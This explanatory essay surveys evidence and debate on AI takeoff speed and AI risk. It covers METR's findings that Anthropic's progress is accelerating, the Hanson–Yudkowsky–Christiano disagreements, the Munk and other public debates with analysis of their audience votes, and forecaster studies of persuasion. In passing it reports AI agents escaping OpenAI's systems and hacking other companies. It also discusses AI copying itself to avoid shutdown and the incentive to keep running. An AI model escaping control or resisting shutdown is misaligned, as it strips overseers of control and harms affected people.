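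METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

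METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

This supports the first half of Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, because AI is now measurably improving the process that produces AI. It doesn't yet support the second half, that this improvement would run away. Suppose what used to be a year's progress now takes six months. If every further year's worth also takes six months, AI advances at double speed. If each year's worth takes half as long as the one before, the times run six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and they never add up to more than a year. METR measured one increase in speed, which fits either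 pattern. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, considered the compounding case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and found that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Hardware is still the main reason to doubt the runaway, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train finished models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up only 1.46 times. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour, or twice as much of both labour and computing power. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason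 to buy more computing power for them, and that counting this purchase brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. That would fit Hanson's view, in which computing resources matter, better than the idea of a mind improving itself on a desktop. But if the company buys the extra chips because AI has made them more useful, AI deserves some indirect credit for them.

The evidence on concentration is mixed. METR studied only Anthropic, so it could not show whether Anthropic was pulling away from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could use what it has learned, as Hanson predicted. But it can also keep that knowledge to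 itself, as Yudkowsky's scenario requires, though he expected incompatible designs, rather than secrecy, to keep rivals from using it.

The assessment also fits part of Christiano's view. AI that was moderately useful for research came before AI that could do all of it. The economic part of his prediction looks weaker. He seems to have expected AI to bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue before any system could easily take over the world, and the world economy has not begun doubling in four years. When Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, interviewed him in November 2026, they discussed why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

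Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the early warning line. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra noted. It amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

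### Where the three men stand

Hanson was still defending his position in 2024, when he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Hanson judged progress by the share of jobs that machines could do more cheaply than people, and on that measure he thought human-level AI could be a century away. He said humans might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. Shapira judged progress by how many kinds of problems AI could solve and how well, and saw rapid acceleration.

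They also disagreed about what had made humans powerful. Hanson credited culture, which lets people collect and spread innovations, and said spreading them usually matters more than inventing them. Shapira credited the brain. He later argued that Hanson's theory implies a sudden takeoff, because an innovation would spread inside one giant AI in under a millisecond. This argument works for ideas an AI can test inside a computer, but less well for knowledge that has to come from factories or hospitals.

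Shapira said he had tried only to find the cruxes, because persuading an opponent wasn't a realistic goal. He then spent five hours with the recording and came up with significantly better replies than he had given live.

Yudkowsky is as worried as ever, but his plans have reversed. In 2006 his institute was asking for money to build a self-improving AI. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He has also called for international limits on large clusters of AI chips. Such limits are sensible if computing power matters, but they would do little to stop a dangerous AI that could run on a desktop computer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published a year after the book, cites AI agents that had broken out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies.

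Christiano has changed his view on timing the most. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them from theft. "I think they should stop that right now", he said.

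The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the dates, this is close to what Christiano might have said in 2016. But superintelligence within a year would leave almost no time for the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. He now puts a third of his probability on an outcome close to Yudkowsky's view of takeoff speed.

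Other people shortened their forecasts in the same weeks in response to METR's measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration.

Late that November Patel invited two AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, to debate what to do next, and they agreed on more than he had expected. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he reports that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both considered that gap fairly small. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

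## AI risk before live audiences

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated mostly in writing, for readers who already followed the subject. Other researchers have debated AI before general audiences, and a few of these events included an audience vote or survey.

One of the earliest public debates about AI was over whether it would work at all. In June 1973 BBC television showed a debate at the Royal Institution titled *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. The mathematician James Lighthill defended that claim. According to AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017), he faced Donald Michie, who had built up AI research at Edinburgh, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and the Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy.

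Lighthill's link to the collapse of British AI funding comes from a report he delivered a year before the broadcast. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, had asked him to assess the field because he was an outsider. Bushell (2025) explains in *Brain boxes* that Lighthill thought computers had helped factories and the study of the brain, but that research aimed at building intelligent robots had achieved little. Money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, which Bushell attributes to the report.

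The dates support him, since American researchers wrote to the council to protest in May 1973, weeks before the broadcast. But the report may not deserve all the credit either. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that the council had steered him at the outset, so he may partly have confirmed what officials already suspected.

The debate didn't bring the speakers closer. In his notes for the event, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms in their own right, apart from their uses and from how brains work, and complained that Lighthill had not even considered this view. In 1982 Lighthill was still defending the changes that followed his report, and Michie was still calling him unqualified in the 1980s. Lighthill had claimed that in proving theorems, the number of possible steps grows so quickly that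 it cancels out the benefit of faster computers. This was accurate for the programs of his day, but language models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad 52 years later.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a series in Toronto, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

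Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four shortly before the debate, and The Hub (2023) published the interviews.

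Bengio's main fear was that once many people had access to AI smarter than themselves, someone would give it harmful instructions, through malice or by mistake. He also thought the AI might cause harm without a malicious user. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running and control its surroundings, and engineers don't know how to specify exactly what they want. He said he would worry even if such AI were 20 years away, because preparing for it would take a long time.

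Tegmark added that AI could be a threat even without malicious use or malfunction. Companies that replace their managers with AI would outcompete those that don't, and the same would go for armies and governments. People would end up with no control over events and no economic value.

LeCun called AI safety an engineering problem like making jet engines reliable. Nobody could have made a jet engine safe in 1930, before anyone had a working design, and he thought the same was true of human-level AI. He expected engineers to build it gradually, test it in isolation and abandon it if they couldn't make it safe. He thought the urge to dominate evolved in social animals, so machines would not have it unless someone built it in.

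Mitchell said AI systems had no desires or agency and journalists exaggerated their abilities. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. Mitchell had looked into the story and found that a person had suggested using a worker and typed in every step, and that GPT-4 had no web access. She expected AI to worsen disinformation and bias but thought society was resilient enough to survive.

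LeCun and Mitchell therefore disagreed about human-level AI. LeCun thought it was coming and that people would control it, whereas Mitchell thought it was too far off to worry about. A listener who rejected one argument could still vote against the motion because of the other.

The motion also gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have voted either way. In remarks quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, a forum post, Tegmark said his side was only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", and LeCun called it negligible. Bengio and LeCun were partly arguing about whether to count the risk before or after precautions. Bengio remarked that LeCun kept proposing solutions to the safety problem, which implied there was a problem to solve. LeCun could answer that a danger is no threat if engineers will certainly fix it.

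### From 67% to 64%

At the start, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. Griffiths asked whether the debate might change their minds, and 92% said yes, which he thought might be a record. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email.

The first result to appear was 61% for the motion and 39% against, which the organisers later changed to 64% and 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing and names LeCun and Mitchell the winners. Global Nerdy's blog post *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts their gain at four points, a difference that rounding could explain.

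Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but the vote does not show this. If the same people voted both times, a three-point fall in support means only that, in every hundred, three more people switched from supporting the motion to opposing it than switched the other way. Three could have switched against it and nobody in favor, or 36 against and 33 in favor, in which case 69% of the audience would have changed sides.

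The swing also depends on how the audience was split at the start. Suppose a debate simply unsettles people, so that the same share *s* of each camp switches sides, whatever the quality of the arguments. If *p* is the share who support the motion at the start, then *sp* leave it and *s*(1 − *p*) join it. The change in support is

*s*(1 − *p*) − *sp* = *s*(1 − 2*p*).

With *p* at 67% and *s* at 10%, the expected change is 0.10 × (1 − 1.34) = −0.034, a fall of 3.4 points. The table gives the expected change in percentage points for other starting positions.

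| Support at the start | 5% of each camp switches | 10% switches | 20% switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| 67% | −1.7 | −3.4 | −6.8 |
| 80% | −3 | −6 | −12 |
| 90% | −4 | −8 | −16 |

The side that starts with more supporters has more people to lose, so it tends to shrink even when neither side argues better. This may be why Hanson, who gained more votes than Yudkowsky in their 2011 debate, found that contrarians usually win such votes. Bengio and Tegmark had to win over opposing audience members at more than twice the rate they lost supporters to keep their share of the vote.

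The three-point fall could have come from about 9% of each camp switching sides at random, or from LeCun and Mitchell persuading 4.5% of the majority while losing none of their own supporters. The totals can't distinguish the two. LeCun and Mitchell won under the organisers' scoring rule, but the result is poor evidence that they argued better. It is no better evidence that Bengio and Tegmark did, because they had most of their final majority before the debate began.

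The email vote makes the result even less certain. The fullest account is von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, by a writer who admits to being heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark. He points out that nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. If 300 randomly chosen people had replied, chance alone would typically have shifted the result by nearly three points in either direction. People who answer the email may also differ from those who don't. Von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie, so support may have fallen further than the official figure suggests.

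Some swings are too large for this explanation. At an earlier Intelligence Squared US debate in New York, the motion was "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence". According to VICE, support rose from 30% to 59%, opposition fell from 41% to 30%, and the undecided fell from 29% to 11%. Even if everyone who stopped being undecided had backed the motion, a net 11 points must still have come from its opponents, so equal switching between the camps cannot explain the result. VICE's reporter was one of those who changed sides. But of the 144 votes cast by online viewers, 87 were against the motion.

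### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, describe a survey of the audience. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models may interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Nobody on stage was committed to the opposite side, so the event was not quite a staged debate.

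About 180 people came. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them, so they could count how many moved in each direction, which the published Munk totals don't show. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability ranges.

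The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. But 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of those who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean began almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so random changes of answer would not have raised it, although they do shrink a large majority in a debate vote.

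The effect was strongest among people who knew least about the subject.

| How much people said they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to appreciate objections like the one about language models. That is possible, but ten experts are too few to show it. Even if experts moved up as often as people who had heard a great deal, there would be about a one in twelve chance that nobody in a group of ten moved up. People also rated their own expertise only after the event, when an hour on the subject might have changed how much they thought they had known.

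The survey had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after a talk on something else, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure on respondents to agree with a speaker they had come to hear. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure, though the answers were anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the paper and was president of an institute that campaigns on the issue, so he had a strong interest in the result.

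The audience was unusual too. Its median estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their median was 5%, although that question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

People also became more confident in their answers, by 0.3 on a five-point scale overall and 0.8 among those who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But newcomers who have just heard one side's case from its best-known advocates are likely to feel surer whether or not it is right. The 2011 debate, which had two opponents, left more people undecided. Nobody surveyed the Harvard audience again, so the change may not have lasted.

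### Debates without a vote

Several of the staged debates about AI in 2025 and 2026 had no vote on the motion. In November 2025 Tegmark debated Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, on the podcast *Doom Debates*. They debated a statement by Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

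In Shapira's transcript *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence and would probably ban useful systems as well. Tegmark replied that the law needn't define it, and that a regulator could instead make companies show that a system would not cause certain harms, much as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe. Ball thought such a regulator would face pressure to block AI that threatened people's jobs.

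Ball and Tegmark were closer on policy than the motion suggested. Ball said he would not support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry much about the results. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government.

Shapira then asked both men for their probability of doom. Ball said "0.01% or something like that", and Tegmark said over 90% if there was no regulation. Shapira concluded that this gap was the crux, and that the two would propose similar policies if their estimates met somewhere around 25% or 40%. But they were estimating different things. Tegmark gave the chance that people lose control if companies are free to release superintelligence. Ball gave the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers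 of people, without assuming that anyone builds a superintelligence. The gap would be smaller if they answered the same question.

The live format also allowed a serious factual error. Tegmark said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, and he repeated the figure over an hour later. The US Food and Drug Administration never approved thalidomide for morning sickness, and the usual estimate is about 10,000 affected babies worldwide, very few of them American. The accurate history would have better supported his argument for a regulator.

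Other organisers have experimented with the format. In *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, Liv Boeree describes an event she hosted in April 2026 on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. After a conventional debate, Kokotajlo and Ball each had to make the strongest case for the other's view, attack his own arguments and look for a solution that combined both views. Boeree asked viewers to comment on whom they found more compelling, but comments can't show how many people changed their minds. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity?*, Shapira (2026) describes facing a series of challengers at a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, where he defended the claim that AI would probably cause human extinction. The audience voted only on when to replace each challenger.

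### The Munk debaters since 2023

None of the four Munk debaters has publicly switched sides. Mitchell had already taken her position two years before the 2023 debate, when she argued against a similar motion on the Munk podcast, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Tegmark's estimate of the danger rose from above 10% in 2023 to above 90% in 2025, though the later figure assumes no regulation.

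Bengio had changed his mind before the debate, and no opponent persuaded him. He told Griffiths that recent progress, which he attributed to more computing power and data, had made him worry about superhuman AI. Von Wendt at first reported that Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

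LeCun made the prediction that is easiest to check. Before the debate he bet that autoregressive language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, would disappear within five years. He expected their replacements to be easier to control and perhaps able to reason and plan. According to a comment on von Wendt's post, he also predicted on stage that language models would soon be obsolete.

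The five years end in June 2028. With 18 months left, the leading AI systems are still language models of this kind, and they have become much better at the reasoning that LeCun said they lacked. At a World Economic Forum session in Davos in January 2025, he predicted that a new paradigm would emerge "within the next three to five years". This claim was weaker than his first, since a new design can emerge without the old one disappearing, and it moved the deadline to as late as January 2030. In a later debate reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed to language models solving new Olympiad problems, but LeCun still said that they lacked a basic understanding of the physical world.

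LeCun had also said that engineers would keep early systems in an isolated environment and could switch them off. The escape of AI agents from OpenAI's systems in 2026 is evidence against relying on isolation, though it was far less serious than the catastrophe in the motion.

Mitchell's description of GPT-4 was fair in 2023 but quickly became outdated, because AI agents now carry out long tasks online without a person typing each step. Her forecast that AI would not soon replace people in every part of life has held up so far.

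Tegmark had told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one. In November 2025, after both dates had passed, Tegmark thought it highly unlikely that any company had developed superintelligence that year. Bengio's range of five to 20 years begins in 2028.

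## Forecasters and AI experts paid to persuade each other

The Harvard audience answered its second survey after about an hour of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, has run two studies that gave participants months. It asked some of the superforecasters identified in Tetlock's earlier research to argue with specialists about whether humanity would survive the century. Participants recorded probabilities throughout, so both studies show how far each side moved, and the second also shows why.

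### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and people who study existential risk at think tanks. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects.

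Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and reasoning.

The institute could reward accuracy on questions that would have answers within a few years. Nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction, so on distant questions it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers. It also offered money for persuading others.

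At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for other causes of extinction, but the gap was widest for AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so near-term events could do little to settle their disagreement about the distant future.

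The people who best predicted other participants' views tended to give lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, but people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own estimate was close to the typical one would have scored well without special insight.

### Eight weeks in 2023

Readers suggested several reasons why views had not converged in the tournament. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the argument that AI could wipe out humanity. One participant had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion declined over the months.

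The institute designed a second study partly to test these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration that ran through April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 above 10%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people or a world economy of less than a trillion dollars a year.

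The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when discussion turned combative.

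| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to 167 times. Nearly all the change in percentage points came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

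At most three of the 22 became less worried because of something a sceptic had told them, so the arguments explain little of even this small convergence. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously while the study was running. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave this as the reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

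### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different views of how the world works in general.

The researchers found moderate evidence that the two groups were not misunderstanding each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents wrote. For example, both groups gave as reasons for doubt that killing everybody is hard, that many things would have to go wrong together, and that the case for danger rests on theory. Most participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but three of the concerned participants and one sceptic were not, and some people still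 thought their opponents had misread them. The researchers also acknowledge that people can summarise an argument without seeing why somebody finds it convincing.

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

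The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the population halving because AI pursued the wrong goals, and human well-being collapsing to below four on a ten-point scale. The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

That agreement did not extend to timing. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone in 2045 and someone who fears that it will make people miserable in 2700 can give the same probability but may want very different policies now.

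A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made the opposite complaint, that the focus on extinction exaggerated the disagreement. He thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction. The study's participants had also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, which partly tests his complaint. With this lower threshold, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%, so the two groups still differed by a factor of 32.

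The remaining disagreement was about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see an AI do something dangerous. In the terms of Aumann's theorem, the two groups had different priors, so hearing each other's probabilities gave them no reason to converge.

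Some sceptics still saw a need to act. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance.

### What a crux is worth

To test whether expectations for 2030 explained the gap, the researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that an event would happen and the risk of an existential catastrophe if it did.

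The researchers then scored each question by its value of information, which is how far the answer should be expected to move a person's forecast. Suppose someone puts the risk at *r*, and thinks a crux has a probability *c* of happening. Her risk would become *a* if it happened and *b* if it did not. Because her present estimate has to be the average of the two, *r* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*, so the researchers could work out *b* from the other three numbers. The value of the crux is

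*c* × *D*(*a*, *r*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*b*, *r*),

where *D*(*x*, *r*) = *x* log(*x*/*r*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *r*)). *D* is zero if the new estimate equals the old one and grows as they move apart. The researchers used logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%. They then compared each score with the highest possible one, the value of an oracle that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens.

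The replication files in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* include the example of a sceptic with the alias Eve, who estimated the risk at 3%. Her crux was whether, before 2030, AI would be behind at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. She gave this a 15% chance, but her risk estimate would still be 3% if it happened, and so also 3% if it did not. The question is important, but it scores zero as a crux for Eve because the answer would not change her estimate.

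Alice, a forecaster in an example from the report, is considering whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If she had said that such attacks would raise her estimate to 10%, their absence would have had to lower it to about 1.8%. The question would then have given her about 8% of what an oracle could. The table uses her example to compare the two.

| Forecaster and crux | Risk now | Chance that the event happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of an oracle's value |
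|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve, AI cyberattacks | 3% | 15% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Eve, if attacks worried her | 3% | 15% | 10% | 1.8% | 8% |
| Alice, AI copying itself | 20% | 35% | 28% | 15.7% | 2% |

An event also gets a low score if it would change a person's mind but almost certainly won't happen. The sceptics said their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters, the second deadlier than the first. They gave this a 0.25% chance by 2030, so the median score was close to zero.

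Sceptics could not have expected to change their estimates much. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, the estimates she might hold in 2030, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must also average 0.1%. She can give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A forecaster who thinks she is likely to be persuaded should change her estimate now.

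The results surprised the researchers. Six much-discussed questions were worth nothing to the median person in either group, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030 and whether governments would require tests before a model's release. Half the participants in each group had at least one question worth 5 to 10% as much as an oracle, but the groups' best questions differed. The concerned group cared most about whether respected researchers in alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend, would change their minds. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds.

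Both groups were therefore partly waiting for their own peers to change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that he has learned something. But if every superforecaster waits for the others, the group will respond slowly to evidence that each member has already seen.

The researchers used a second score to measure whether a question would bring opponents closer. One of the best questions was whether METR, then known as ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said that if it happened, her risk estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance and would worry slightly less if it did not happen. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between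 a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 points, or about 5%.

They did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so the small value of each crux does not rule out a larger shift when many point the same way.

### Selected for disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, which may explain the result. People who have thought hard about a question and reached an extreme answer are probably the hardest to persuade. Eleven people on each side also can't show how common either view is among experts. The concerned group came largely through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study and was worried about AI.

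The researchers needed participants who disagreed because they wanted to find out why thoughtful people do. Adversarial collaborations in other sciences also start with opponents, and *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants said they had changed their beliefs. The 2022 tournament did not choose people by their forecasts about AI, and it produced as little movement as this project did.

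The reply supports the finding that committed opponents barely changed each other's views, but it does not show that the same is true of undecided people. The newcomers at Harvard changed their views much more in an hour. The tournament also had a selection problem. Experts were hard to recruit, and one reader suggested that those who agreed to spend months on it were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, possibly including the idea that AI could end civilisation.

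### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to the outcomes of four questions about AI. Three used standard tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was about AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had expected in 2035 and experts in 2030.

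| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts were better guides to it. But the four results are far from independent, because they all reflect the same general improvement in language models. If we count them as one piece of evidence, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

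The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters on AI, where it made their forecasts more accurate.

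Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results so far give no general reason to trust the worried participants over the sceptical ones, or the reverse. The experts did better on the AI questions, but those measured how capable AI would become, and a person can be right about that and wrong about whether AI will kill people.

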